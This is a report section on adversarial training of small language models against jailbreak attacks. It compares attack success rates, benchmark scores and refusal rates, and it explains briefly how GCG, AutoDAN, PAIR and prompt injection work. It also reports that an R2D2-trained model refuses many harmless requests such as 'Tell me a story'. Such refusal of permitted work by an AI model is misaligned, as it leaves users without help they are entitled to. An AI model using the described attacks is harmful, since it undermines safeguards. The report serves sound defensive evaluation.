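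### Results on attacks and ordinary use

The table gives results for three small open models and one trained with R2D2. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test scored as a percentage, and MT-Bench rates conversation out of 10. The last three columns show how often each attack got a harmful answer across 40 test requests. GCG adds a computed string to the request, AutoDAN evolves new wordings of the request, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request.

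| Model and training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, ordinary | 60.3 | 7.3 | 100% | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr, CAT | 56.7 | 5.5 | 99% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Zephyr, R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.7 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.3 | 6.7 | 100% | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral, CAT | 50.7 | 5.8 | 100% | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
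| Phi-3-mini, ordinary | 69.4 | 8.1 | 97.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 67.3 | 7.4 | 65% | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 67.2 | 7.5 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training against embedding attacks clearly helped against text attacks, even though the simulated attacker never produced any text. The embedding attacks were essential to this improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained two models with the same kind of loss but no attacks, the success rate of GCG changed by only 2.5 percentage points.

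Protection against rewritten requests was much less reliable. CAT barely reduced the success of PAIR on Mistral and did not reduce it at all on Phi-3-mini, probably because rewriting a request replaces most of its tokens and moves it far outside the small region around the original embeddings. Malware detectors trained on small changes to feature vectors similarly failed against real attacks.

Xhonneux and colleagues say that Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted every attack, but their results include another attack that succeeded on 17.5% of requests. With only 40 requests, an attack that never succeeded in the test could still have a true success rate of about 7%. When they removed the limit on changes to the embeddings, the attack broke all their models. This should happen if gradients still help the attacker, so it suggests that gradient masking did not cause the good results.

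The R2D2 figures come from the developers of a rival method. They are also inconsistent, because PAIR's success rate is 60% in the results table and 40% in the main text.

### Needless refusals

R2D2 scored well on MMLU but refused more than half of the 40 harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues traced part of this discrepancy to how researchers usually format test prompts. Safety tests use the chat format that marks who is speaking, but tests such as MMLU normally leave it out, so a model can refuse nearly everything in conversation and still score well on tests like MMLU.

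Most of the harmful requests in the R2D2 model's training data were commands, and the model apparently learned to treat the form of a command as a sign of harm. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when asked politely whether it could tell one. Image networks with label leaking similarly learned to recognise the attack's pattern.

The harmless requests used the same style as the harmful ones, so they exposed this fault especially well. In a broader test on 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, the R2D2 model refused 308, or about 5%. Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217, which is much closer than the 42.5% and 99% in the table suggest. (The 99% can't be exact, since one refusal in 40 would give 97.5%.)

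Both methods also made Zephyr noticeably worse at conversation, and CAT lowered its MT-Bench score from 7.3 to 5.5. Xhonneux and colleagues did not test any model with more than about 7 billion parameters, so these losses may not apply to the much larger models in commercial use.

### Deployed language models

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have each described training deployed models to resist simulated attacks. Their 2025 reports on Gemini, the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser and Claude's browser use focus mainly on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for a user. None of the three claims that its training guarantees safety. Independent researchers have since got past several published defences for language models, including some that relied on adversarial training.

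A developer's own tests can show that a new model resists certain attacks better than the last one, but they are much weaker evidence of how it will fare against an attacker who starts work after the release. If Wu had published only the fall from 65% to 3%, readers could not have known that a little more training could produce an attacker that won 75% of games. A report is more informative if it states how much effort went into new attacks on the finished model, and whether anyone outside the company made them.

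What a success rate means also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A 1% success rate could describe a model that resists 99% of attackers however often they try, or one that almost any persistent attacker can beat.

Outsiders could check the claims about KataGo because its old versions are still available to download. Companies often change their language models and usually keep the weights private, so once a company withdraws a model, outsiders cannot repeat the original test or try a newer attack on it.
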